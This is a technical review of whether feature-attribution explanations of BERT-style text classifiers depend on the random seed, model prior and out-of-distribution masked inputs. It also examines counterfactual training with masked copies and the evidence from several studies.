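Zafar and colleagues asked how far an explanation reflects a model's "data-specific" behaviour if it also scores well on an untrained model. They recommended measuring the score on untrained models as a baseline before using that score to evaluate a method.

The result is less surprising given that SHAP describes the function a network computes. Even when the weights are random, some tokens affect that function's output more than others, and a faithful method should find them. This fits the view of Hase and colleagues that a score can be true of a model without reflecting what the model learned. But the experiment doesn't isolate behaviour that is independent of training data, because the "untrained" classifiers used encoders pretrained on billions of words, and some of those encoders had also been trained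 on the task. Zafar and colleagues suggested randomising the pretrained part as a next step.

### When two models count as equivalent

Zafar and colleagues called their pairs of trained models "almost functionally equivalent" and concluded that the explanation methods had failed. Their test is based on an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks should get the same explanation if they give the same output for every input. This includes altered inputs, but Zafar and colleagues checked only the labels of ordinary texts.

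Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it depends only on the function that a network computes. Two networks with the same function would have an overlap of 100. The measured overlap was 56, so the trained models must compute different functions somewhere on the line between the baseline and the text. The baseline was a row of unknown-word tokens, so most of that line runs through inputs unlike any in training. Hase and colleagues would expect models to agree on real texts and diverge on unfamiliar inputs like these.

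Vanilla gradients use only the real text, and their overlap between the two trained models was 68. SHAP ran the models on more than two thousand altered copies of each text, and its overlap was 65. If unfamiliar inputs were the main source of disagreement, SHAP should have had a much lower overlap than vanilla gradients. This comparison is only suggestive, because the gradients overlapped just as much with those of an untrained model and may agree for reasons that have little to do with the task.

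In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) ran a larger version of the seed test. They took ten copies of BERT pretrained from different random weights, fine-tuned each on film-review sentences, and compared the explanations of every pair. Their method, ALTI, uses only the real text to estimate how much each token contributes to every other token's representation in each layer, then combines these contributions across layers. ALTI's explanations agreed more closely across seeds than those of gradient methods, which they took as a sign of robustness.

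Agreement across seeds is not a merit in itself, because a method can look stable by overlooking what the seed changed. If two models work differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the encoder. In the experiment with the untrained model, it would have given the trained and untrained classifiers identical explanations, because the two share an encoder. Its stability among the ten BERT models means more, since their encoders differed and ALTI also had the best Comprehensiveness (0.317, against 0.223 for the best gradient method).

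### Sentences instead of words

In a follow-up, *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues repeated the tests with whole sentences as features, using film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. With SHAP and BERT on film reviews, the top sentences for two trained models matched exactly in 53 per cent of cases, but the top tokens never did. A trained and an untrained model had no top sentence in common in 49 per cent of cases, and no top token in common in 8 per cent.

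Part of this contrast comes from the number of items compared. The reviews average ten sentences, so the top quarter is two or three of them. Two random picks of two sentences would share none 62 per cent of the time, and two random picks of three would share none 29 per cent of the time. With more than fifty top tokens, two random picks are very unlikely to share none, so the 49 and the 8 are hardly comparable. The 53 per cent is more impressive, since random picks of sentences would match exactly about 2 per cent of the time or less.

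Sentences did not always have an advantage over tokens. On the Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, tokens agreed better across seeds than sentences did, by 4 to 25 points depending on the encoder. With Integrated Gradients, sentences usually agreed better across seeds, but in ten of twelve cases they also overlapped more with those of the untrained model.

Zafar and colleagues calculated SHAP scores for sentences both by removing whole sentences and by adding up the usual token scores within each sentence. For BERT on film reviews, the two models agreed more on sentences than on tokens, by a median of 20 points with removal and 17 with addition. Addition uses the same kind of altered texts as the token scores, so more natural altered inputs can't explain the 17 points. The models apparently agreed about many sentences but divided the credit differently among the words in them.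 Redundant evidence would have this effect, but sentence scores hide any disagreement within a sentence, whatever its cause. For RoBERTa, agreement on sentences was 5 points higher than on tokens with removal and 3 points lower with addition.

Explanations can also disagree when the model stays the same. SHAP samples only a small fraction of the possible combinations of tokens, so its scores vary from run to run. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on the same BERT classifier and the same film reviews, and found that overlap between runs was higher for sentences than for tokens, by a median of 62 points. Overlap can't exceed 100, so for at least half the reviews the typical overlap between two runs was 38 or less for tokens. That is lower than the 68 that the earlier study found between two *different* BERT models on the same kind of review. Perhaps the earlier study drew the same random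 combinations for both models, which would have cancelled much of the noise. Sampling noise is still another possible source of apparent seed dependence.

The choice of explanation method also affects the explanation. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, applied five explanation methods to models that predict students' success in online courses. The methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models, and expert educators disagreed about which explanations to trust.

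### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some disagreement between models is unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model and define three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature *j* above feature *k* whenever *j* is more important in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it ranks one feature above the other in every pair.

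Suppose one seed produces a model in which *j* matters more than *k*, and another seed produces a model in which *k* matters more. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say *j* above *k*. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place *k* above *j*, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

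The theorem takes the reversal between models as given. It applies whether the reversal comes from redundant features or from odd responses to altered inputs, and to any importance score, including scores that involve no removal. Correlated features are a common reason for reversals, as a linear model shows. Let the outcome depend on two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ and equal true weights, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a model takes $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ from one weight and adds it to the other, its expected loss rises by

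$$\frac{\delta^2(1-\rho)}{2\sigma^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.98, this penalty is one-fiftieth of what it would be for uncorrelated features, so a shift seven times as large incurs about the same penalty. Because the penalty differs little between one division of the weight and another, small random influences can determine which feature receives more weight.

Caraker and colleagues tested this on a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of them closely related. They trained 50 gradient-boosted models, each made of many small decision trees that correct the errors of the trees before them. All the models had the same training data and test set. The seed affected only which 80 per cent of the rows were used to train each tree. Caraker and colleagues then ranked the measurements by their average SHAP score.

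Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 102 (23 per cent) were unstable, meaning that more than a tenth of all pairs of models ranked the two measurements in opposite orders. This threshold is low, since three models out of fifty that rank the two differently from the rest are enough to exceed it. A separate, similar experiment in the same paper found 67 unstable pairs (15 per cent). When the split between training and test data also varied with the seed, the number rose to 162 (37 per cent), so studies that change both at once overstate the effect of the seed.

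Correlation alone did not make a pair of features unstable. In the experiments with varying splits, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons. Mean area and mean number of concave points, which had a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2 per cent, because one clearly mattered more than the other. A consumer loan dataset had several correlated features but no unstable pairs, for the same reason.

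A ranking can also depend on which examples are in the training set, even if the initial weights and the order of training stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80 per cent of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

Small neural networks were less stable than the trees, with 380 unstable pairs (87 per cent). To check for sampling noise, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and ran SHAP on it twenty times with different background samples, the data rows that supply replacement values for removed features. In this test 47 pairs were unstable, and 18 when they used larger samples. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks rather than SHAP's sampling.

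They also report a smaller, preliminary test on text. They fine-tuned a distilled BERT on film-review sentences with five seeds and ranked the tokens by the attention they received. The order of 14.5 per cent of neighbouring token pairs, such as "not" and "bad", differed between runs. The rankings were otherwise very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Attention scores come from the real sentence, so altered inputs did not cause these differences.

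Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over 25 or more models and reporting features with nearly equal scores as ties. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not explain why one particular model rejected a loan application.

### Redundant evidence and unfamiliar inputs

Redundancy can make explanations depend on the seed even when the inputs are unaltered. Suppose two features are exact copies and a linear model gives them the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. On ordinary data, only the sum of the weights affects the output. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. The seed therefore determines which copy looks more important, for the same reason that it determines the response to a MASK token that never occurs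 in training. Vanilla gradients would show this difference without removing any features, so no choice of Replace function would make the explanations from two runs agree.

In this example the two causes are hard to separate. Models with different $w_1 - w_2$ behave differently only on inputs where the copies have different values, which never occur in the data. Removing one copy and keeping the other creates such an input. The breast cancer data come close to this case. A removal method that replaces only the perimeter can produce a nucleus with a very large area and a small perimeter, which is geometrically impossible. When features are strongly correlated, redundancy is itself a source of OOD inputs. Training on inputs with missing features could help where a new Replace function can't, because it would give the model labelled examples in which the copies differ.

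A text often contains several words that support the same label, although they are rarely exact copies of one another. Suppose a logistic sentiment model reads a review with three positive words, "brilliant", "moving" and "gripping". One run gives them weights of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another gives them 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. MASK has a weight of zero in both runs, so masking a word only removes that word's weight. Both models are 99.8 per cent confident that the review is positive. Masking "brilliant" lowers the first model's confidence by 1.7 points and the second's by 1.4, and for "gripping" the figures are reversed. If each model's explanation showed only its top word, the two explanations would have zero overlap, although the models are nearly the same.

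Conversely, two models can have the same top tokens but very different Sufficiency scores. In the earlier example, the two runs with opposite MASK weights had scores at opposite ends of the range, but masking one word at a time would rank the words of a review in the same order for both, so their overlap would be 100. A test that compares top tokens can therefore be very sensitive to redundancy and completely miss the problem that Hase and colleagues describe. Real networks are not this simple, but the example is a reason to compare the models' confidence on altered inputs as well as the order of the tokens.

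Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, ruled out redundant evidence as a factor by giving the models no evidence at all. They generated sequences of twenty tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on this data with ten seeds each, and the models scored at chance level. They then used six explanation methods to pick the most important token in each test sequence, and recorded how often each position was picked.

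These position preferences differed between seeds for every method and both models, by more than random picks would explain. On a scale from 0 (identical preferences) to 1, the average difference was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. Redundant evidence can't be the reason, because no token carried any evidence about the label. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole reason either, because the differences also appeared with vanilla gradients, which use only the real sequence. Odd responses to removed tokens are probably not the main cause, since LIME, which depends on removing tokens, was among the most consistent methods across seeds.

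Kamp and colleagues compared only the models' overall preferences, not their explanations of individual inputs. Two models with different preferences must disagree about some inputs, but models with the same preferences could still disagree about all of them. A model that has learned nothing may also behave differently from one that has learned something. On real sentences about causes and effects, where the models were almost always right, the differences between seeds were only 0.03 to 0.15. But that test distinguished three positions instead of twenty, which alone lowers the differences.

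Kamp and colleagues cite the OOD argument of Hase and colleagues but say it does not apply to their own artificial data, because the training and test sequences come from the same distribution. That is true of the original sequences but not of the copies with missing tokens that LIME and SHAP rely on.

Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency were close to zero for these models, from −0.07 to 0.01, so removing tokens hardly changed their confidence. This may help explain why SHAP looked so good on the untrained classifiers in the 2021 study. Its metric counted label changes, and a nearly undecided model can change its label after a tiny shift in confidence.

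These experiments partly separate the causes. Explanations vary with the seed even when they come from gradients or attention on real inputs, so seed dependence does not require OOD inputs. They also vary when the labels are random, so it does not require redundant evidence either. The comparisons do not show how much OOD inputs add. Zafar and colleagues named both redundancy and OOD inputs as possible causes in 2021, but their experiment could not separate the two effects, and neither the random labels of Kamp and colleagues nor the repeated SHAP runs of Caraker and colleagues measure the contribution of OOD inputs. Measuring it would require two groups of models trained on the same task data, and so with the same redundancy, but with only one group also trained on altered inputs. If models with different seeds agreed much more in that group, on confidence as well as on rankings, unfamiliarity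 would be the likelier explanation, unless the extra training had also changed how the models use redundant words.

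## Counterfactual training: the method and what theory says it achieves

Hase and colleagues trained two such groups. Their remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to put altered texts into the training data, so that a classifier has already learned from texts full of gaps before anyone explains its predictions. They call this Counterfactual Training, and it adds a few operations to each step of ordinary fine-tuning:

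1. Take a batch of labelled texts, say 16 film reviews.
2. For each text, choose one of four shares at random: 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent.
3. Copy the text, keep that share of its tokens, picked at random, and remove the rest with a Replace function.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Add the copies to the batch, which now holds 32 texts, and update the weights as usual.

A twenty-token review yields a copy with one, two, four or ten tokens left. If $e_n$ is the random selection for text $x_n$ with label $y_n$, the loss over *N* texts is

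$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log f(x_n)_{y_n} + \log f(\text{Replace}(x_n, e_n))_{y_n}\Big]$$

The removals are random because real explanations take too much computation. A single explanation can take 1,000 runs of the model, and training would need one for every text.

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) independently arrived at nearly the same method for models that write or translate text. They searched for the smallest set of earlier words from which a model would still predict the same next word, which required running the model on incomplete contexts. GPT-2 handled these badly. When the only visible word was "the" and it wasn't at the start of the text, the model's top prediction for the next word was another "the". Fine-tuning on contexts with random words missing reduced the problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*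 (2023) also uses random masking during fine-tuning.

If each of GPT-2's 1,024 tokens had a 50 per cent chance of being kept, training would almost never include short contexts. Vafa and colleagues calculated that 99 per cent of contexts would keep between 464 and 560 tokens, and that the chance of keeping fewer than ten would be below $10^{-284}$. They therefore used the full context half the time and otherwise chose the number of tokens to keep uniformly at random, from one to the full length.

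*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different method. The method generates changes to an input that would reverse a model's decision, such as the lower debt that would get a loan approved, and trains the model so that these changes lead to realistic cases. It does not remove features.

### The ideal prediction from a fragment

The theoretical case for random removal rests on a property of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Take all the training copies that show the same fragment *v*, meaning the same visible words in the same places, and let $p(y \mid v)$ be the share of them with label *y*. The model receives the same input each time, so it must give the same probabilities $q(y \mid v)$ each time. Its average loss on these copies is

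$$-\sum_y p(y \mid v)\log q(y \mid v) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares. If 85 of 100 copies that show only "terrible" come from negative reviews, the best prediction is a 0.85 probability of "negative".

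So far this holds for any choice of gaps. When the choice is independent of both the text and the label, the positions of the gaps also carry no information, and $p(y \mid v)$ is the probability of the label given the visible words. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for masks that keep each feature with probability one half, and uses the result as the basis for a separate model that scores explanations. The probability need not be one half, but the proof covers only fragments that have some chance of appearing in training.

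Let $x_S$ be the selected words and $x_{\bar S}$ the remaining ones. For a model at the minimum,

$$\text{Sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_S), \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\bar S})$$

Every term depends only on the data distribution, not on the initial weights, the order of the data or the regularisation. Any two models at the minimum for the same task therefore get identical scores for the same explanation, whatever their architecture. If two CT models differ in how easy they are to explain, at least one of them has not reached the minimum.

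*Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives a closely related formula from the requirement that a classifier's outputs on complete inputs and on fragments together obey the laws of probability. They do so only if the output on a fragment equals the average output over all complete inputs that contain it, weighted by how likely each input is. The ideal CT model meets this condition, while standard training doesn't constrain outputs on fragments.

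Vafa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial language for which the right answer can be calculated. Each sequence starts with 17 random zeros and ones, and its last token gives whichever digit was more common. Suppose a model is given only three of the 17 digits, all of them ones. For ones to be in the majority, at least six of the 14 hidden digits must also be ones, which has a probability of 0.79. The predictions of a model trained only on complete sequences did not reflect this uncertainty, whereas those of a model trained with random words missing came close to the correct probabilities. The two models performed equally well on complete sequences, so a test on ordinary data would not have shown this difference.

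The ideal also removes the seed's influence on how a linear model divides weight between two identical features. Counterfactual training includes examples with one copy visible and the other hidden, and the label is equally predictable from either. The loss is therefore symmetric in the two copies' weights, and for a logistic model its only minimum is where those weights are equal. A logistic model still can't reach the ideal, because it would have to be equally confident with one copy visible or both, but the copies' combined contribution to its logit doubles when both are visible.

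### The lone MASK after counterfactual training

The sentiment dictionary shows the effect in numbers. One detail of the method needs changing first, because Hase and colleagues round the number of kept tokens up, and a one-word text would keep its only word. Suppose instead that the altered copy of every word is a lone MASK, and that 60 per cent of the words in the dictionary are positive. Averaged over the copies, the gradient for the MASK weight is

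$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{MASK}}} = \sigma(b + w_{\text{MASK}}) - 0.60$$

Under standard training this gradient was always zero. Now it is zero only when the model predicts "positive" for the lone MASK with probability 0.60. The run that started at +1.5 predicts 0.82, so training lowers its weight, and the run that started at −1.5 predicts 0.18, so training raises its weight. Both stop where $b + w_{\text{MASK}} = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If both runs still predict "positive" for "delightful" with probability 0.90, the results are as follows:

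| | Start at +1.5 | Start at −1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASK prediction, standard training | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Importance of "delightful", standard training | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| MASK prediction, counterfactual training | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Importance of "delightful", counterfactual training | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A negative word predicted with equal confidence has an importance of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 in both runs. It scores higher than "delightful" because negative words are rarer in this dictionary, so seeing one moves the prediction further from the base rate.

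Regularisation still has a small effect on the prediction. If each step moves the MASK weight by a tenth of the gradient and weight decay removes a thousandth of the weight, with the bias staying at zero, the prediction settles at 0.596 instead of 0.60. Weight decay alone had pulled it to 0.50.

The same model can handle longer reviews if the words are independent given the label. Its bias then represents the base rate, each word adds its own evidence, and MASK has a weight of zero. Sufficiency for the earlier twenty-word review, which the model labels positive with confidence 0.90, now depends on the word kept, not on the seed. Keeping "delightful" gives a confidence of 0.90 and a Sufficiency of 0, while keeping a neutral word such as "film" gives a confidence of 0.60 and a Sufficiency of 30 points.

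### Finite data and limited networks

Words in real reviews are not independent, and no network is trained on every fragment. A text of 24 tokens, about the average length in SNLI, has 2.7 million fragments of 12 tokens. Over the ten passes through the data that Hase and colleagues used, the network trains on ten altered copies of each text. It has to generalise to all the other fragments, and its architecture, pretraining and seed all affect how it does so.

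Jethani and colleagues measured how far a single model trained on random subsets of features falls short of separate models trained on each subset. They used three artificial data sets with 11 features, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The single model came within 0.005 of the separate models on two data sets but fell short by up to 0.027 on the third, enough to swap the two lowest-ranked of four explanation methods. A text classifier has far more possible subsets of features.

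Hase and colleagues therefore write that they cannot guarantee that their training eliminates the influence of the prior and the seed, but they expect it to resolve social misalignment "to a great extent".

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

At the exact minimum of the training loss, the model gives the right probability for every fragment, however it was chosen. Short of that minimum, the choice matters because explanation methods pick fragments that random removal rarely produces. If a copy of a twenty-word review keeps two words at random, any particular pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being kept, so the two most telling words will probably never be the only ones left in a training copy.

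Search methods make this worse by favouring fragments on which the model's confidence is too high. Suppose 1,000 fragments are all equally informative, and the model's confidence on each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The fragment with the highest confidence will then be about 16 points too high on average. Random removal in training can shrink such errors, but a search will still find the largest that remain.

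The obvious alternative is to train on the fragments that explanation methods choose. Hase and colleagues tried this in limited ways, such as using real explanations only in the last pass through the data. The supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* describes three obstacles. The explanations change as the model changes, so the training data can shift with every update. Even the reduced version took a lot of computation, and they had to use the model from a particular point in training, which might not be the most accurate one. The resulting Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness scores were also sometimes similar to those of standard models, so they concluded that the models were less robust to altered inputs than the CT models.

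That last inference is weak. The model may have scored like a standard model because one pass was too little training, or because it had learned to handle exactly the fragments in the test, in which case the good scores would be warranted. Measuring accuracy directly on the chosen fragments would help to distinguish these explanations, but the supplement does not report it for these trials.

Training on chosen fragments is also risky in principle, because the choice itself can reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues studied L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from them. With a single pixel per image, the two networks correctly classified 96.0 per cent of handwritten digits. A classifier trained on random masks classified only 11.4 per cent correctly from the same pixels, about the rate expected from guessing. The first network had identified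 the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had feared could happen with text. A classifier trained on its own explanations could learn a similar code. Random masks match the test less closely, but they can't reveal the label.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead adjust the test to fit the training. They fine-tune a model on inputs with a limited share of features removed at random. To score an explanation, they remove a random subset of the features it selects, never exceeding the limit used in training. For example, if an image has 100 patches, the limit is 10 per cent and the explanation selects 40 patches, each test removes ten of those 40. The removed patches then resemble those in training in number and scatter, though they all come from the explanation's selection. The test therefore no longer measures the effect of removing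 all the selected features at once.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They then removed important features and calculated a correlation that would be −1 if the ranking were correct. For one explanation method on small photographs, the usual test gave +0.81, meaning it tended to rate noisier explanations as better. Random partial removal without fine-tuning gave 0.20, and their full method gave −0.60. On film-review sentences, with an older type of text network, all three versions gave −1.00, so the usual test already ranked the explanations correctly.

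The training texts also don't fully match those used to measure comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness keeps four different shares of the tokens, but the altered copies of Hase and colleagues include only the lowest, 50 per cent. Their models therefore never learn from texts with between zero and about half of the words missing. A network could learn to treat any gap as a sign that most of the text is gone, and become less confident when a single word is missing, whichever word it is. It could also interpolate sensibly between complete texts and heavily reduced ones, but the training loss favours neither behaviour. Drawing the number of kept tokens from the whole range, as Vafa and colleagues did, would supply the missing cases.

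### Labels for damaged texts

Keeping the original label may look like a mistake. For example, if the copy of the negative review "The film is not good" keeps "film", "is" and "good", the model is trained to classify these words as negative, although most readers would take them for praise.

Hase and colleagues reply in the supplement that the model's input includes the gaps as well as the words, so its best prediction uses the visible words and allows for the chance that a missing word would have changed the label. The derivation supports this argument. Presumably, most reviews with "film", "is" and "good" in those positions are positive, and a minority contain a "not". Training on the original labels teaches the model this proportion, whereas relabelling every copy by how it reads would make the model too confident about fragments.

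The reply depends on the input showing where words were removed. Slice-out deletes words without marking the gaps, so the copy becomes "film is good", which could be a complete review. The model then has to give the same prediction for complete short reviews and identical remnants of longer ones, which shifts its prediction on the complete review towards the one that fits the remnants. Based on their experiments, Hase and colleagues still recommend slice-out for counterfactual training, along with the attention mask and the MASK token.

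The choice of training label also affects what the scores describe. Hase and colleagues train on the correct label of each text, not on the model's own prediction. *Explaining by Removing* lists methods that instead train a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions when features are missing. The two targets are nearly the same for an accurate classifier, but they may often differ on Evidence Inference, where even the best standard model labels only 58.81 per cent of the test reports correctly. A CT model's confidence on a fragment could then reflect what the fragment implies about the right answer more than how the model treats the complete report.

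### The cost in accuracy

In theory, counterfactual training does not worsen a model's predictions on complete texts. A complete text and a text with visible gaps are different inputs, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough data could make the best prediction for both. In practice, the altered copies take up some of the capacity and training time that the network would otherwise use for complete texts.

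Hase and colleagues found that counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets. The largest drop was on Evidence Inference, from 58.81 to 57.35 per cent, followed by MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, from 68.96 to 67.76. Accuracy was practically unchanged (89.66 and 89.72) on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a document. They call the gap small but consistent, but the evidence for consistency is weak. Each figure comes from a single model, the best of ten seeds on validation data. Even if the two kinds of training were equally good, the same kind would come out ahead on five or more of the six data sets 22 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues saw no loss in translation quality, and GPT-2's predictions on complete texts improved slightly, probably because the test texts resembled the fine-tuning data more than the original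 training data.

Whatever the exact size of CT's drawback, it affects the model that people use. Hase and colleagues' objection to retraining also applies to their own method, unless the CT model replaces the standard one. Developers therefore have to adopt CT before deployment, and it can't explain the decisions of a standard model already in use.

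## Tests of whether training on masked inputs makes them familiar

If counterfactual training works, the resulting model should treat masked text as ordinary input. Researchers can't measure familiarity directly, so they have used two proxies, which are the model's accuracy on masked texts and how typical its internal activations look. Training on masked texts improved both. But the objection to OOD inputs is that the model's responses to them depend on the model prior and the random seed, and a model could do well on both measures while its responses still depended on them.

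### Accuracy on texts with random gaps

In 2021 Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a data set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with ten seeds for each combination. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell with each of the five Replace functions. They removed the same tokens for every function, so if accuracy fell further with one function than with another, the filler was the likely cause. This largely avoids the problem Hooker and colleagues had raised, that it is hard to tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. The comparison isn't perfect, because slice-out also hides where the gaps were, and marginalising adds new words that may point to the wrong label.

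Among standard models, the attention mask and the MASK token did the least damage. The table gives the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best function, in points of accuracy:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

The gap to the weaker functions was often wider. On SST-2, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more when zero vectors replaced words than when MASK tokens replaced the same words. Pretraining plausibly explains this difference, since it included many MASK tokens but nothing like a zero vector in the middle of a sentence. The fine-tuning data were the same in both cases, so the model prior seems to have affected how well the classifier performed with each replacement.

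Marginalising was regularly more than ten points behind the best function, which is surprising because its inputs look the most like real text. Part of the difference may come from how Hase and colleagues measured accuracy. For the other four functions, they made ten damaged copies of each text, each with different gaps, and took the majority label. For marginalising, they used only one copy because the method was so slow.

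Voting over ten masked copies is considerably easier than classifying one. Even with 80 per cent of the tokens removed, a given token has only an 11 per cent chance of being missing from all ten copies, so together they show about 89 per cent of the text. Voting also cancels errors. If a two-label classifier labelled 60 per cent of single fragments correctly, and its errors were independent, a vote over ten would be right 73 per cent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Errors on fragments of the same text are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Still, the experiment probably understates how badly a standard model handles a single fragment, which matters because Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness score fragments one at a time.

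Hase and colleagues tested counterfactual training only for BERT on SNLI. They trained ten new models for each Replace function except marginalising. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged texts than standard models, and the differences between Replace functions nearly disappeared. They report one difference that remained significant, of 2.23 points between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

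The standard models made twenty passes through the data, and the CT models made ten passes with twice as many inputs in each, so more training does not explain the gain. The CT models also had no more words to predict from than the standard models did. Therefore, where the gain was largest, at least 22.9 points of the standard models' errors came from something other than missing information.

The near disappearance of the differences between fillers may be better evidence than the gain. In theory, the filler should stop mattering once a model has learned which labels go with the visible words. Four groups of models, each trained with a different filler, reached almost the same accuracy, as they would if the visible words had become the main limit on accuracy. The similar results could also reflect a shared shortcoming, since all the models started from the same pretrained BERT.

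The test covers only part of what explanation methods do, because it removed tokens at random, whereas an explanation method selects tokens for their effect on the model. The training copies always lost at least half of their tokens, so only the condition with 20 per cent removed shows whether the models can handle inputs with fewer tokens missing than in training. The paper's discussion gives no separate figure for that condition. The models were also trained on only 10,000 examples per task, fewer than were used to train most of the models that Hase and colleagues later explained.

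### Equal accuracy and different responses

A test of accuracy on fragments can miss differences in Sufficiency, because accuracy records only whether the top label is right. Suppose two models are both 97 per cent confident in the correct label of a complete review. Given one fragment of it, the first is 55 per cent confident in that label and the second is 95 per cent confident. Both count as correct, but the Sufficiency of the fragment is 42 points for the first model and 2 points for the second. If the models differ only in their seed, the seed caused the whole 40-point gap.

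Equally accurate models can also make different mistakes. Two classifiers that each label 70 per cent of fragments correctly might agree on every fragment or on as few as 40 per cent. Hase and colleagues plotted the spread of accuracy across the ten seeds in each group, but that spread could be narrow in either case.

Such differences occur even on complete inputs. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained image classifiers with different seeds and explained their predictions with SHAP. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from. The explanations score 1, meaning fully consistent, if this classifier does no better than guessing, and 0 if it is always right.

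ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits had an average accuracy of 99.47 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 points between runs, but the consistency of their explanations was 0. Support vector machines, whose training leaves much less to chance, scored 0.94 for consistency. A score of 0 means that the explanations differed reliably between seeds, even though accuracy was nearly identical. The explanations may still have had something in common, because a small but systematic difference in a few pixels is enough to tell the models apart. Explanations could still differ between seeds in the same way when counterfactual training improves accuracy.

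### Masking at every rate

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained on a wider range of masking rates, including the lighter masking that Hase and colleagues had left out of training. They masked every second text in a batch and left the rest complete. For each masked text, they drew a rate at random between 0 and 100 per cent and masked each token with that probability. They chose which checkpoint to keep by testing the model on two copies of the validation data, one complete and one masked.

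They trained two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 and 355 million parameters, each with five seeds on 16 data sets. The tasks included sentiment, medical diagnosis, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability and answering questions about a text.

In general, nobody knows how accurate a model should be on a half-masked text. The expected accuracy is easier to determine for a completely masked text, because only its length remains. Unless the length helps predict the label, a model can do no better than always choosing the most common label. In BoolQ, a data set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, doing so is correct for 62 per cent of the test questions. A model that does worse is treating the masks as evidence. On average over the 16 data sets, models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below the most-common-label baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it.

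The baseline is a useful check on BoolQ but has little power on evenly balanced data. In SST-2, the most common label covers only 51 per cent of the test sentences. As in the example of the lone MASK, one seed might produce a model that calls every blank sentence positive, and another seed a model that calls every one negative. One model would score 51 per cent and the other 49, although the seed had determined every answer. On RTE, which has two labels, the baseline is 47 per cent. The label that was more common in training is presumably the rarer one in the test set, so a model that always gave the other label would beat the baseline.

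Even on unbalanced data, the check doesn't measure confidence. A BoolQ model that answers "yes" to everything gets the same score whether it is 51 or 99 per cent confident, but the difference would greatly affect an explanation metric.

In 11 of the 16 data sets, each input has two texts, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked only one of them. In BoolQ, for example, they masked the passage but left the question. The remaining text may contain clues to the label, so a model that matches the majority score could still be well below the best possible score.

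More surprisingly, they report in their appendix that training on complete texts alone often worked too, provided that they used masked validation texts to choose which checkpoint to keep. This is likely because RoBERTa starts with some understanding of masks from pretraining and gradually loses it during fine-tuning, so stopping at the right point preserves it. If so, good behaviour on masked texts may depend a good deal on the prior, even in a model that has also trained on them.

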